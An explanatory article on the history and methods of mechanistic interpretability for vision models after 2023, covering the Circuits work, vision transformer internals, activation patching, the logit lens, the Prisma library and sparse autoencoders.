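# How software, shared model weights and workshops rebuilt mechanistic interpretability for vision models after 2023

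## Vision interpretability before 2023, and the terms needed to follow its return

Mechanistic interpretability is the branch of AI research that explains a neural network's behaviour by identifying the internal features and computations that produce it. A network learns these computations in training, as millions or billions of adjustable numbers (its weights, or parameters) settle into values that give good answers. Because programmers don't write the computations themselves, they can end up with a system that recognises a dog in a photograph without knowing how it does so. Researchers in the field try to recover the computations, much as an engineer might work back from a compiled program to readable source code.

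Much of the early work in mechanistic interpretability studied image classifiers. In 2021 the researchers who had led it turned to language models, and most of the field followed. From 2023 a smaller group, mostly in universities, brought the methods back to images, particularly to vision transformers, a newer kind of network. This return came with shared software, published model weights, tutorials and recurring meetings that many projects can use. Some accounts credit this infrastructure with the return, while others point to the spread of models that handle both images and text, or to academic laboratories that had worked on vision throughout.

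### The Circuits work at OpenAI

In 2015 Google published DeepDream, a program whose psychedelic pictures came from an attempt to see how neural networks process images. *The Building Blocks of Interpretability* (Olah and Satyanarayan, 2018), a Google Brain post of 6 March 2018, described how the team had continued the scientific side of that project. The team's main method was feature visualization, which the article *Feature Visualization* had described the year before in the online journal Distill. A researcher starts with an image of random noise and picks one neuron, a unit in the network that outputs a number. The researcher then uses derivatives to find small changes to the pixels that would raise that number, and repeats the process until the noise becomes a picture of something the neuron responds to. Google released Lucid, a free library for making these pictures, with the *Building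 Blocks* article, according to the technology publisher Packt.

Chris Olah took this line of work to OpenAI, where his team began studying InceptionV1, an image classifier with roughly 10,000 neurons, neuron by neuron. InceptionV1 is a convolutional network, which applies the same small filters at every position of an image and builds each layer's output from the layer before. Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) opened the Circuits thread, a series of Distill articles on InceptionV1, with *Zoom In* on 10 March. They made three claims, which they called speculative. The first is that networks consist of features, which correspond to single neurons or to combinations of neurons in a layer. The second is that weights connect features into circuits, small subgraphs that carry out an understandable computation. The third is that similar features and circuits form in different networks.

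Their most thoroughly worked example was a family of curve detectors in an early layer of InceptionV1. Each neuron in the family responds to a curved line with a radius of about 60 pixels in one orientation, and together they cover the full circle. Olah and colleagues offered seven arguments that these neurons detect curves. Feature visualization produces curves, and the photographs that excite the neurons most contain curves. Artificial drawings of curves also excite them; straight lines and sharp corners mostly do not. When the researchers rotated an image, one detector gradually stopped firing and the detector for the next orientation started. The other arguments came from the weights. For one of them, the team set all the weights by hand, following its own understanding of the algorithm, and got neurons that behaved much like the originals. Cammarata, Goh and colleagues (2021) later devoted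 a separate article, *Curve Circuits*, to that reconstruction. The evidence that the neurons detect curves is strong, but the team conceded that it does not rule out some rare second stimulus, and gathering it took a great deal of work for one family of simple features.

Many neurons were hard to interpret this way. One in InceptionV1 responds to cat faces, the fronts of cars and cats' legs, and the researchers found no common property among the three. They called such neurons polysemantic. If a neuron that responds to five features feeds another that responds to five, the single weight between them stands for 25 possible connections between features, and a researcher can no longer read the circuit off the weights. The suspected cause was superposition, in which the network spreads each feature over several neurons, presumably because it has more features to represent than neurons.

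OpenAI launched a website called Microscope in April 2020 to let others check such findings. It had pictures for every significant layer and neuron of several well-known vision models. The software news site InfoQ (2020) counted eight models, while OpenAI gave both eight and nine in its announcement. OpenAI made the pictures with Lucid, a job that can take hundreds of hours of computing on graphics processors, and gave each neuron its own link. If a researcher claimed that a neuron detects cars by combining a wheel detector and a window detector from the layer below, a colleague elsewhere could look at all three neurons in seconds, instead of spending minutes generating the pictures.

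### The move to language models

The team did not stay together long. OpenAI (2020) announced on 29 December that Dario Amodei, its vice president of research, was leaving to start a new project with "a handful of OpenAI colleagues". The announcement does not name Olah, but the introduction to a 2021 podcast interview, 80,000 Hours' *Chris Olah on what the hell is going on inside neural networks*, says his time as head of OpenAI's interpretability team ended that month. The project became Anthropic, and Olah lists himself among its co-founders on his website. Anthropic's *Transformer Circuits Thread*, which collects its interpretability work, dates the original Distill series from March 2020 to April 2021, so the last of the vision articles came out after he had left OpenAI.

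The shift to language models was public by 22 December 2021, when Elhage, Nanda and colleagues published *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*. They wrote that language models were being used more and more widely and that their makers kept discovering unanticipated behaviours, some of them harmful. The Circuits thread had tried to reverse-engineer vision models, but nobody had made a comparable attempt on language models. Size was a concern from the start. In the 80,000 Hours interview, Olah put the largest circuit his team had carefully understood at 50,000 parameters; the largest language models already had hundreds of billions. The Anthropic researchers therefore began with toy models of one or two layers.

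The researchers moved to language models because of what those models were used for and what might go wrong with them, not because of the tools available. Olah's group left vision interpretability, for which it had a library, a website and a journal series, and then had to build its own software for language models. Anthropic describes some of that software on the same page.

OpenAI's later interpretability work was also on language models. In May 2023, the software developer Willison (2023) noted in *Language models can explain neurons in language models* that the company had used GPT-4 to describe individual neurons in its much older GPT-2. A year later, Willison (2024) reported in *Extracting Concepts from GPT-4* that OpenAI had decomposed GPT-4's internal representations into 16 million patterns.

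The vision tools aged quickly. Lucid runs on the first version of TensorFlow, Google's machine-learning framework. According to its notes, it does not support TensorFlow 2, and its volunteer maintainers can offer little technical help. The repository index Ecosyste.ms lists the project as created on 25 January 2018, last changed on 6 February 2023 and since archived, which means that people can still copy the code from GitHub, the code-hosting site, but the owners accept no further changes. By then its methods had been ported to PyTorch, the rival framework, under the name Lucent. Distill had gone on hiatus by the time the Anthropic group published its first results. Microscope was still online and worth browsing at the turn of 2023, but it is unclear how long it lasted after that. Its first set of models predated the vision transformer, which Google researchers introduced in October 2020.

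### How image models looked from the language side

At the turn of 2023 Neel Nanda, one of the researchers behind the Anthropic framework, published a long list of open problems in mechanistic interpretability, with a chapter on image models. He began the chapter by warning that his expertise was in language models and that he would not be surprised if he had made errors or missed good problems. He admired the Circuits results, which had helped to convince him that reverse-engineering a neural network was possible at all, but he thought that very few people had worked on them and that they had left many loose ends.

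Even so, he did not urge people to return to vision, because he wanted to understand the most capable future systems well enough to help make them safe, and he expected language models to matter more for that. He guessed that, other things being equal, an extra hour of work should go to language. But he also wanted the field to diversify its research, distrusted predictions about which architecture would dominate, and told readers drawn to images to follow their curiosity.

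His chapter is good evidence of how the subject looked to someone inside language interpretability, but poor evidence that vision research had stopped, a limitation his disclaimer covers. He told readers not to bother learning the version of TensorFlow that Lucid needs. He suggested that they might extend TransformerLens, his own library for language models, to vision transformers if the existing image software fell short, and a later library, Prisma, did this. His open problems included whether the techniques for image circuits and for transformer circuits could be combined in a vision transformer, and which of them would fail.

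### A vision transformer, step by step

Methods developed on language models could be brought back to images because a vision transformer (ViT) shares most of its components with a language model, whereas InceptionV1 shares few.

A model that uses patches of 32 × 32 pixels cuts a 224 × 224 colour photograph into a grid of 7 × 7 = 49 patches that do not overlap. Each pixel has three colour values, so each patch holds 3,072 numbers. A learned linear map turns these into a vector of fixed length (768 numbers in the common "base" size of the model) called the patch token, the counterpart of a word or word fragment in a language model. The model then adds a CLS token (short for "class") at the front of the sequence, bringing the total to 50 tokens. The CLS token starts out the same for every image and gathers information about the whole picture as the computation goes on. The model also adds a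 learned position vector to each token, because the tokens would otherwise contain no information about where each patch was in the photograph. With patches of 16 × 16 pixels, the same photograph yields 14 × 14 = 196 patch tokens plus the CLS token.

The 50 tokens then pass through a stack of blocks with the same structure, 12 of them in the base size. Each block has two layers. The attention layer moves information between tokens, and the MLP layer (for multilayer perceptron, a small conventional network that contains the neurons) processes each token separately. Each layer adds its output to the token's vector instead of replacing it, and the running sum is called the residual stream. Elhage and colleagues compared the stream to a communication channel, because it computes nothing itself but every layer reads its input from it and writes its output back to it. Because the stream is a sum,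 a researcher can split the final CLS vector into its starting value and the 24 layer outputs added to it, and estimate how far each one pushed the model towards its answer.

An attention layer consists of several attention heads that work in parallel, 12 in the base size. For every pair of tokens i and j a head computes a weight A(i, j), which fixes how much token i receives from token j; for each i the weights add up to one. The head also computes from every token a value vector v(j), the information on offer. Token i then receives the weighted sum

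r(i) = Σ A(i, j) · v(j), taken over all tokens j,

and after one more linear map the head adds the result to token i's residual stream. If a patch shows a dog's ear, a head might give high weight to the patches with the snout and the other ear, so that the ear's token comes to carry information about the whole head. Elhage and colleagues stressed that the two halves of this operation are separable. One set of weights settles where information comes from, and another settles what moves.

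After the last block, a classifier uses only the CLS token, not the 49 patch tokens, to compute a score for each of the 1,000 categories in ImageNet, the standard collection of labelled photographs.

### Activations, hooks and sparse autoencoders

Weights stay fixed after training, while an activation is a value the network computes for a particular input, such as the output of one neuron or the residual stream of the ear patch after block six. Most experiments in the field record or change activations. Researchers do this with hooks, which are pieces of code attached to a named point in the network that run whenever the computation reaches that point. A hook can save the activation there or replace it before the next layer uses it.

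Ablation means removing a component's contribution and observing what the network can no longer do. The simplest way is to set the contribution to zero, but this can mislead because later layers may never have received a zero there in training, so many researchers substitute the component's average over many images. Activation patching is more selective. The researcher runs the network on two images, such as a dog and a cat, copies one activation from the dog run into the cat run, and checks whether the output moves towards "dog". If it does, the copied activation carried information that the network used.

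All these experiments need a unit to work on, and polysemantic neurons are poor ones. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small additional network that rewrites an activation as a combination of a few entries from a large learned dictionary. Researchers often treat each entry, or latent, as a candidate concept. In October 2023, Anthropic reported that an SAE had extracted many interpretable features from a one-layer language model.

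### Where vision and language transformers differ

The first vision transformers were classifiers, but two other families matter more for later interpretability work. CLIP, which OpenAI released in 2021, trains an image network and a text network together so that a photograph and its caption produce similar vectors and mismatched pairs do not. DINO, which Facebook's AI laboratory released the same year, learns from images alone, without labels or captions. One copy of the network learns to match the output of a second, slowly changing copy that receives a different crop of the same picture.

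CLIP's training affects what its neurons respond to. In the 80,000 Hours interview, Olah described a neuron in an early, convolutional version of CLIP that responds to the colour yellow, the written word "yellow" and written words for yellow things, such as "lemon". His team had not seen neurons like that in ordinary image classifiers.

A vision transformer's input is continuous, so a researcher can brighten a pixel by an arbitrarily small amount. Feature visualization depends on this, and words can't be changed gradually in the same way. Other experiments are easier with language. To test how a language model keeps track of names, a researcher can swap "Mary" for "John" and leave the rest of the sentence unchanged. It is hard to make such a clean swap in a photograph, because replacing a dog with a cat also changes the outline, the fur and the shadow on the grass.

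A language model also has a vocabulary, and its last step turns a vector into a score for each word or word fragment in it. Researchers can apply that step early, to the residual stream of a middle layer, to see which words score highest at that point. A vision classifier has only its 1,000 labels, and it learned to assign them from the CLS token, so applying them to a patch token uses the classifier in a way it was not trained for. With CLIP, researchers can compare the image's final vector with the vectors of phrases they choose, but DINO has no words to compare with.

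Attention runs in both directions in a vision transformer. In the usual kind of language model, a token can receive information only from itself and earlier tokens, so an attention head working on 50 tokens has 1,275 weights that can differ from zero, compared with 2,500 in a vision transformer. A researcher studying the tenth word of a sentence can rule out the eleventh as an influence on it, but cannot rule out any image patch by its position, because the bottom right corner of a photograph may affect the top left from the first block onwards.

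The training goals also differ. A language model learns to predict the next token at every position, so researchers can measure the effect of ablating a head by how much worse the predictions become. A vision classifier learns to predict one label for a whole image, CLIP learns to match images with captions, and DINO learns to produce matching outputs for two views of the same image. None of these goals defines a correct answer for an individual patch, so researchers who ablate a head in a vision transformer must first choose a task on which to measure the effect.

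## The case that missing software held the field back

Sonia Joseph announced Prisma, a free software library, in *Laying the Foundations for Vision and Multimodal Mechanistic Interpretability & Open Problems* on 13 March 2024. Joseph, who worked in Blake Richards's laboratory at Mila, an AI research institute in Montreal, wrote the post with Neel Nanda and modelled Prisma on TransformerLens, his library for language models. She wrote that language interpretability already had strong conceptual foundations, many papers and a thriving community, while research on other kinds of data lagged. Her first goal for Prisma was shared infrastructure that would make it easy to run the standard language techniques on other data, starting with images.

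The Prisma team made the argument more directly in a short paper of April 2025. It runs in three steps:

- Good tools and public model weights helped to drive the recent advances in language interpretability.
- Vision researchers lacked accessible software and pretrained weights, and this held back similar progress.
- Supplying the software and weights should therefore bring similar progress in vision.

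The Prisma roadmap, a planning document the team shared online, says success would be "a renaissance in multimodal mechanistic interpretability research", with many papers, blog posts and code releases, a lively chat server and niche sub-communities. That makes the last step of the argument a prediction that could turn out wrong.

The history of language-model interpretability only partly supports the first step. The Anthropic group turned to language models and wrote its own software for them in 2021, and TransformerLens followed in 2022, so in that case the interest came before the tools. TransformerLens may well have let many more people join in, but public interest in language models was growing over the same years, and the two effects are hard to separate. The second step is easier to check. Lucid, the old vision library, depended on a version of TensorFlow that researchers were abandoning,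 and TransformerLens did not handle vision models. The last step is an argument from analogy, and it assumes that plenty of people wanted to study vision models and that a lack of tools stopped them.

One commenter under Joseph's post argued that mechanistic interpretability had not yet done anything useful in any domain, so the main task was to show that it could work at all. The commenter considered branching out to images a reasonable bet but hardly crucial. Joseph replied that she mostly agreed and that the point might change how she presented the project. If the commenter is right, better software for images could lead to a lot of research without solving the field's biggest problem.

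The claim that missing tools held vision interpretability back can mean several things, and each needs different evidence. The strongest version is that researchers could not do the experiments at all, which a single group that managed without the tools would refute. A weaker version is that the experiments were possible but slow. Evidence for that would be how much the tools reduced hours of work or lines of code. Even small reductions could matter, since a student may drop an idea that takes a week to test and pursue one that takes an afternoon. Tools may also have changed what people studied, by drawing them to the models and methods that the software supported. This is the hardest version to establish, because it depends on what the same researchers would have done without the tools.

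Some evidence comes from language-model research, where *NNsight and NDIF* (Fiotto-Kaufman, Loftus and colleagues, 2024) recorded the largest open model studied in each of 184 interpretability papers. Even after much better open models came out, 60.6 per cent of the papers published since February 2023 used models that scored below 40 per cent on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge on which random guessing scores 25 per cent. The researchers suggested that engineering and infrastructure might be part of the reason. They may be right, but small models are also cheaper to run and easier to understand, and a count of papers can't show which of these reasons influenced the choice of model.

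### What Prisma does

Prisma existed before its developers remodeled it on TransformerLens. An early project page, Joseph's *ViT Prisma* (2023), gives instructions for training small vision transformers and offers $5 to $20 to anyone who finds a conceptual error in the code. The security company Safety reproduces the notes for version 0.1.0 in its listing *Vit-prisma*. The developers described that version as a snapshot taken before they restructured the library into a vision counterpart of HookedTransformer, the central component of TransformerLens. They wrote that the next version would have full hook management and activation caching.

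PyTorch has its own hooks, but researchers can attach them only to modules, the parts that make up a model, such as a linear map or an attention layer. The hooks expose only a module's inputs and outputs. If a programmer writes the whole attention computation as one module, the attention weights A(i, j) are computed inside it and discarded before a hook can read them. Programmers also choose the modules' names, so the same quantity can have different names in two models.

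TransformerLens avoids this problem by using its own version of the transformer, which passes every intermediate quantity of interest through a named hook point. Prisma does the same for images with a class called HookedViT. For instance, `blocks.9.hook_resid_pre` refers to the residual stream just before block 9, and `blocks.11.attn.hook_z` refers to the outputs of the attention heads in block 11. Both libraries number blocks from zero, so block 11 is the last of twelve.

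With the names in place, a researcher can run the model on an image and save every activation in a cache, a table indexed by name, then look up any of them without running the model again. For a base-size model with 50 tokens, the cache holds 12 × 50 × 768 = 460,800 numbers for the residual stream, recorded before each of the 12 blocks, and another 360,000 for the attention weights of all 144 heads. The researcher can also intervene by writing a short function that returns a replacement for the activation at a named point. Ablation and activation patching both work this way and differ only in what the function returns.

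Keeping the TransformerLens names made it easier for people to move from language models to vision models. Joseph advised newcomers to get a strong foundation in language interpretability first and pointed them to ARENA, a course with exercises in TransformerLens. Someone who had learned there to patch each head of a language model in turn could reuse much of the same code on a vision transformer, with a different model, inputs and measure of success. The names also made results easier to compare, because "z" in block 11 meant the same quantity in both kinds of model.

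The first release in this form supported only the plain vision transformers in timm, a large public collection of image models for PyTorch, TinyCLIP, a reduced version of CLIP, and one video transformer. The team also trained nine tiny vision transformers so that researchers could study behaviour in isolation. Eight had one to four layers, with and without MLPs. The ninth had three layers and used patches of 32 × 32 pixels, because the others' attention grids were too large for the library's interactive viewer. The larger patches reduced the number of tokens from 197 to 50, which cut each head's attention grid from 38,809 weights to 2,500.

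| | March 2024 post | April 2025 paper |
|---|---|---|
| Models | timm vision transformers, TinyCLIP, one video transformer | More than 75 vision and video transformers |
| Weights trained by the team | Nine tiny vision transformers | More than 80 sparse autoencoders |
| Methods | Activation patching, logit lens, logit attribution, attention viewer | Caching, circuit analysis and visualization, plus training code for sparse autoencoders, transcoders and related networks |
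| Teaching material | Three notebooks | A wider set of educational resources |

After the first release, the Prisma developers had marked the basic tutorials and the video transformer as done on their roadmap. They still had to test the interpretability methods on the video model, document all the functions and reach full test coverage. Volunteers did part of this work. One wrote in *Open-Source Multimodal SAEs*, a blog post of 10 January 2025, that he had improved the evaluation of sparse autoencoders, written a native version of CLIP's text encoder and added support for more models. He also found Prisma useful in his own research on adversarial attacks, which are small changes to an image that make a model misread it. As a contributor he is not a neutral witness, but his account shows one way such a library grows, with users adding the parts they need.

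### A patching experiment, worked through

Activation patching was one of the main methods that Prisma brought over from language, and it requires a measure of how far a patch moved the model's answer. *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (Zhang and Nanda, 2023) describes the usual procedure in three runs. In the clean run, the researcher gives the model an input such as "The Eiffel Tower is in" and caches the activations. The corrupted run uses a different input, such as "The Colosseum is in". The patched run repeats the corrupted input with one activation restored from the clean cache, to see whether the answer moves from "Rome" back towards "Paris".

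The preferred measure uses logits, the raw scores that the model gives to each possible answer before it converts them into probabilities. The logit difference LD is the logit of the clean answer minus the logit of the corrupted one. The share of the difference that a patch restores is

share restored = (LD_patched − LD_corrupted) / (LD_clean − LD_corrupted).

A share of 0 means that the patch did nothing, and 1 means that it brought back the clean result completely.

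The following numbers are invented. Suppose the clean image shows a Border Collie and the corrupted image a tabby cat. On the collie photograph, the model gives "Border Collie" a logit of 13 and "tabby cat" a logit of 7, so LD_clean is 6. On the cat photograph the logits are 8 and 12, so LD_corrupted is −4. The researcher runs the cat photograph again with the output of one attention head copied from the collie run, and the logits become 11 and 9.5. LD_patched is 1.5, and the share restored is

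(1.5 − (−4)) / (6 − (−4)) = 5.5 / 10 = 0.55.

The model now gives "Border Collie" the higher score, although the patch restored only a little over half of the difference. With these numbers, the label changes once the patch restores more than 40% of the difference, so a researcher can't learn much about the size of the effect from a changed label alone.

Zhang and Nanda recommended the logit difference over probability partly because probability can hide components that work against the right answer. Suppose patching a second head lowers the difference from −4 to −5. The share restored is −0.1, which is easy to see on a chart. If the model chose only between the two labels, the probability of "Border Collie" would fall from 1.8 to 0.7 per cent, a change that a researcher scanning a chart of 144 heads could easily miss.

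Joseph reported a real case of this kind, in which patching a single head, head 4 in layer 11, changed a model's answer from "tabby cat" to "Border Collie". She patched only the head's output for the CLS token, which is the weighted sum r(i) of the value vectors with i set to CLS. In a base-size model, this is a vector of 64 numbers. According to Joseph, it gathers information from the image patches showing the cat's ears and face, following the head's attention pattern. The finding fits the architecture, because the classifier uses only the CLS token and a head in the last block is one of the last components that can change it.

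The result was preliminary, and Joseph presented it that way. She reported that the label changed but gave no figure for the share restored. She described the operation as patching and as "a minimum ablation", and elsewhere in the post wrote that the head seems to push the model from "Border Collie" to "tabby cat". The two descriptions are compatible if the head normally pushes the model towards the cat label in a picture with both animals, and the model chooses the dog label once the head's contribution is removed. Her list of open problems included whether the head did the same for other pictures of cats and dogs, and what made up the rest of the circuit.

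### Reading the patches with the classifier

The other method that Joseph demonstrated at length was the logit lens, the usual name for applying a model's last step to the residual stream of an earlier layer. With no vocabulary to score, Joseph used the classifier's 1,000 ImageNet labels. She treated each patch token as though it were the CLS token and fed it to the classifier, without any further training. If x(p) is the residual stream at patch p after some block, the scores are

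s(p) = W · N(x(p)) + b,

where N is the model's final rescaling step and W and b are the classifier's weights. Each patch gets the label with the highest score. This amounts to deleting all the layers between the chosen one and the classifier. To make the results easy to take in, she replaced the labels with emoji and laid them over the picture.

In a photograph of a cat sitting in a toilet, the patches showing the cat got the label "cat" and those showing the toilet got the label "toilet". The labels formed a segmentation map, which divides a picture into the objects it shows, although the model had learned only to give one label to a whole photograph. Joseph noted that Gandelsman, Efros and Steinhardt had recently obtained segmentations from CLIP by splitting its image vector by location, and that her result extended theirs to plain vision transformers.

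This is partly to be expected, because a patch token starts as a description of its own pixels and each layer adds to the residual stream instead of replacing it, so some local information is likely to remain. But the architecture does not guarantee that a classifier trained only on the CLS token can use that information. The evidence is a handful of pictures, and Joseph did not score the segmentation against outlines drawn by people, so its quality is unknown.

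The method also makes mistakes. In another picture, it labelled the centre of a green apple "bagel", and in a photograph of children it gave the label "abaya", a loose robe worn by some Muslim women. Joseph thought the "abaya" label might reflect the children's ethnicity and attributed it partly to the classifier's 1,000 labels. None of them is "child", so the lens gives the closest available label.

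Applied layer by layer, the lens seemed to show that the model labelled the cat a dog just before block 9 and did not identify it correctly until just before block 10. The lens gave poor results in earlier layers, which surprised a commenter and, by her own account, Joseph too. She suggested that the layers may not use the same coordinates. A direction that the classifier reads as "cat" after the last block could represent something else after the third, in which case the early labels would be wrong even if the model had already recognised the cat. She warned that the existing results might be misleading and recommended checking them with a tuned lens, which adds a small trained translation step for each block.

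These demonstrations support the argument about tools because they are easy to repeat. Each came with a notebook that a newcomer could run and adapt to other pictures. Joseph also used the interactive viewer to look through the attention heads, which someone who had to write the viewer first might never have done. This search turned up heads in the first layer that follow simple geometry, including one that picks out corners and another that picks out edges.

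### What general tools could already do

A researcher in early 2024 did not need Prisma to run any of these experiments. The cat and dog patch, for example, takes only a few lines of code. In the usual timm code, the outputs of the twelve heads are joined end to end into one vector of 768 numbers, which is the input to the next linear map. Head 4 (the fifth, counting from zero) occupies numbers 257 to 320, and an ordinary PyTorch hook on that input can replace those 64 numbers for the CLS token. The logit lens takes even less code, because the residual stream after each block is the block's output. The attention weights are harder to get, and a researcher may have to change or rewrite the attention code to see them.

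General libraries shortened such work further. Baukit, released in 2022, helps researchers record and edit the activations of PyTorch models. NNsight, which Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues described in July 2024, works on any PyTorch network, whereas they said TransformerLens was limited to language transformers. The researcher writes an experiment as ordinary code inside a marked block, and NNsight records the operations as a graph and runs them as part of the model's computation. It can also send the graph to a shared server, so that people can experiment on models too large for their own machines.

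Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues, who developed NNsight, compared it directly with plain PyTorch hooks. They set three neurons in a language model to a high value so that it would complete "The truth is the" with the opposite of what it would normally say. This took six lines of code with hooks and three with NNsight, a small saving on an example they had chosen themselves. They also timed the libraries on three language models. Activation patching took about the same time in most cases, although TransformerLens was slower on the smallest model. Gemma-7B took about 22 seconds to load with TransformerLens and about 6 with NNsight, probably because TransformerLens converts every model's weights to its own standard format. They concluded that researchers with their own hardware should choose a library for its usability, its features and how well it fits their existing work.

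That loading time reflects a design difference that also matters for Prisma. A library that rebuilds each model in a standard form has to support every new architecture separately, and a conversion mistake could make the model behave slightly differently from the original. In return, every supported model uses the same names and exposes the same quantities. NNsight leaves the original model alone and works with new architectures at once, but its users have to learn how each one is laid out. The gap has since narrowed. NNsight's page on PyPI, the public index of Python packages, now shows a logit lens for a language model in four lines and lists support for tracing computations inside a module and for diffusion models, which generate images.

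A competent programmer could do this work with hooks, so the strongest version of the argument, that vision researchers could not do it without a dedicated library, is weak. The argument that a library saved time is better, though the saving in any single experiment is modest. Most of the saving probably came from working examples, consistent names across models, and not having to find out where timm stores a particular attention head, none of which show up in a count of lines of code. Newcomers would have gained much more from these than an experienced engineer who mostly used one model.

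### The shortage of good image pairs

Seven months before the Prisma post, another group released a tool for much the same reason. Palit, Pandey and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Vision-Language Mechanistic Interpretability*, wrote that the causal methods from language research "remain unusable for multimodal models", because adapting them required considerable changes to the architecture. They adapted one of these methods, causal tracing, to BLIP, a model that answers questions about pictures, and published the code. They called their tool the first of its kind for a vision-language model and hoped it would invigorate research in the area.

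BLIP encodes the picture, combines it with the words of the question in a question encoder, and produces an answer in a decoder. Palit and colleagues asked about colours. BLIP answered 80 per cent of colour questions correctly, compared with 26 per cent of location questions and 3 per cent of counting questions. The counting score was low partly because BLIP writes "3" where the dataset expects "three". They corrupted the picture by multiplying all 577 of its embeddings (the vectors for its patches and for the whole image) by random noise. They then restored the activations of the question encoder and the decoder from the clean run, one layer and one word at a time. They calculated the share restored with the formula given above, using the probability of the correct answer instead of the logit difference.

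In averages over 200 examples, only the last layer of the question encoder had much effect, and in the decoder the effect was clearest in the last three layers. Palit and colleagues suggested that BLIP might process the picture and the words separately until the end, or that the final layers might override earlier ones that still mattered a little. They chose the noise strength by trying a range of values and acknowledged that its role was unclear.

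A month later, Zhang and Nanda compared adding noise with replacing a word by a similar one in language models. When they looked for the layers that recall facts in GPT-2 XL, noise produced a sharp peak around layer 16, two to five times as high as the peak from word replacement, which barely stood out. In another task, the two methods picked out different attention heads as important. They suggested that noise gives the model inputs unlike any in its training data, so its normal mechanisms break down and the experiment measures something else. They recommended word replacement, which gives the model another ordinary sentence.

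Images had no obvious equivalent. In a talk abstract, *Foundations in Multimodal Mechanistic Interpretability*, William Rudman, then at Brown University, wrote that multimodal models remained underexplored because researchers lacked effective ways of corrupting images for causal analysis. He had given the same explanation in a June 2024 paper with colleagues including Vedant Palit, the BLIP tool's first author.

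Golovanevsky, Rudman and colleagues (2024), in *What Do VLMs NOTICE?*, proposed using pairs of real photographs that differ in one respect. Some pairs came from an existing dataset that labels pictures by subject, verb and object, so a puppy lying on grass could be matched with a goat lying on grass. Other pairs showed faces with different expressions, or objects in different states, such as a modern and an old building. When the researchers repeated the patching in BLIP with these pairs, they found that the middle layers mattered, whereas with noise they again detected only the last layer. They also used an image generator to change part of a photograph, such as by putting a man on a chair instead of on sand, and got results close to those from the real pairs.

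Golovanevsky and colleagues concluded that noise is unreliable. They cited Zhang and Nanda for the view that it can produce illusory results, but Zhang and Nanda had explicitly declined to go that far, and in some arithmetic tasks they found the sharper peak with word replacement. No one knows independently which layers of BLIP should matter. Part of the case for the photograph pairs is that they highlight the middle layers, as earlier studies of language models had done, but a method can match expectations and be wrong. Still, two kinds of realistic pair gave similar answers and noise gave a different one, which is good reason to distrust the original finding that the picture matters only at the end.

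The BLIP episode counts against the view that missing software alone held the field back. Palit and colleagues had built and shared working software, but their main result still depended on how they had corrupted the image. Prisma would not have helped with that, since a patching function will copy an activation from any run the researcher chooses, however poor the comparison. But Rudman's explanation accounts for less than Joseph's. The logit lens, the attention viewer and sparse autoencoder training don't require a corrupted image, so a lack of image pairs can't explain why vision researchers were slow to adopt them.

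Patching activations between two photographs in a vision transformer is difficult even when the pair is well chosen, because patches in the same position may show different things. The twentieth patch may show the puppy's ear in one photograph and grass in the other, so copying its activation across changes much more than the animal. Golovanevsky and colleagues patched activations at the words of the question, which stay in the same positions whichever picture goes with them. Joseph avoided the problem by patching the CLS token, which has the same role in every image. Rudman described another solution in the same talk, a dataset in progress called VisualCounterfact, in which he and his colleagues change one property of a common object, such as turning a yellow banana purple. If only the colour changes, every patch still shows the same part of the banana, which is about as close as a photograph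 can come to swapping "Mary" for "John" in a sentence. The Prisma roadmap also listed a simplified set of pictures for testing visual reasoning, but the developers had not yet marked it as done.

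## Shared pretrained sparse autoencoders for vision models

Besides its software, the Prisma team published the weights of more than 80 sparse autoencoders (SAEs). Without published weights, a researcher must train an SAE before there are any latents to study. Training takes computing time and repeated runs to find good settings, and a newcomer may not recognise a bad result. *A suite of Vision Sparse Autoencoders* says that CLIP-Scope, a collection that was online by October 2024, was released in the hope of sparing other researchers "the drudgery of training sparse auto encoders from scratch".

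Published weights also let different groups study the same latents, which software alone can't do. In the Circuits work, everyone who loaded InceptionV1 had the same neurons because they were part of the model. Latents come from a separate training run that starts from random numbers, so two groups that run the same code on the same model can end up with different dictionaries. Latent 7,000 might respond to dogs' ears in one and to nothing recognisable in the other. If both groups download the same file, one can claim that latent 7,000 detects ears and the other can test the claim on new photographs.

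Such a file has a narrower use than a library because it fits one model at one point in the computation. It also needs software to run it. Ohio State University's saev is another SAE library for vision, and a page of its documentation, OSU NLP Group's *Inference*, explains how to use its weights. Downloading and loading an SAE takes a few lines of code. The next step, which the page calls "the hardest part", is to pass an image through the vision transformer and record activations at the layer on which the SAE was trained. Prisma's hooks do this, so its weights and software are more useful together.

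### How a sparse autoencoder works

An SAE has an encoder, which turns an activation into latent values, and a decoder, which turns those values back into an approximation of the activation. Let x be an activation of d numbers, such as the residual stream at one patch, and let m be the number of latents, which is much larger than d. The encoder computes

z = ReLU(W_enc (x − b_dec) + b_enc),

where W_enc is a learned table of m × d weights, b_enc and b_dec are learned offsets, and ReLU replaces every negative number with zero. The result z has one value for each latent, and a latent is active if its value is above zero. The decoder then computes

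x̂ = W_dec z + b_dec.

Each column of W_dec is a direction in activation space, and together the columns form the dictionary. The reconstruction x̂ is the sum of the active latents' directions, each multiplied by its latent's value.

In the standard version, often called a vanilla SAE, training minimises

loss = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σ |zᵢ|.

The first term is the reconstruction error. The second is the L1 penalty, which is λ times the sum of the latent values, where the researcher chooses λ. Researchers would rather penalise the number of active latents directly, but that number changes in jumps, so it provides no gradient for training.

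A small example shows why the penalty leads to sparse descriptions. Suppose the activation has only two numbers, (3, 4), and the dictionary has three directions, (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8), all of length one. The SAE can rebuild the activation exactly by setting the first two latents to 3 and 4, or by setting the third to 5. The latent values add up to 7 in the first description and 5 in the second, so the penalty is lower for the one with a single active latent. The directions need a fixed length because otherwise training could reduce the penalty just by shrinking the latent values and lengthening the directions.

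The penalty also tends to make a vanilla SAE's latents weaker than they should be. With λ = 1, the loss is lowest when the third latent is 4.5 rather than 5. The error is then 0.25 and the penalty 4.5, for a loss of 4.75, whereas exact reconstruction gives a loss of 5.

The top-K variant avoids this by dropping the penalty. The encoder calculates a score for every latent, keeps the K highest and sets the rest to zero. Training minimises only the reconstruction error. The researcher chooses the number of active latents in advance instead of searching for a λ that produces it. The sample code in *Overcomplete*, a Kempner Institute library that Thomas Fel wrote at Harvard, trains such an SAE on squared error alone, with 16,000 latents, of which 10 may be active at a time.

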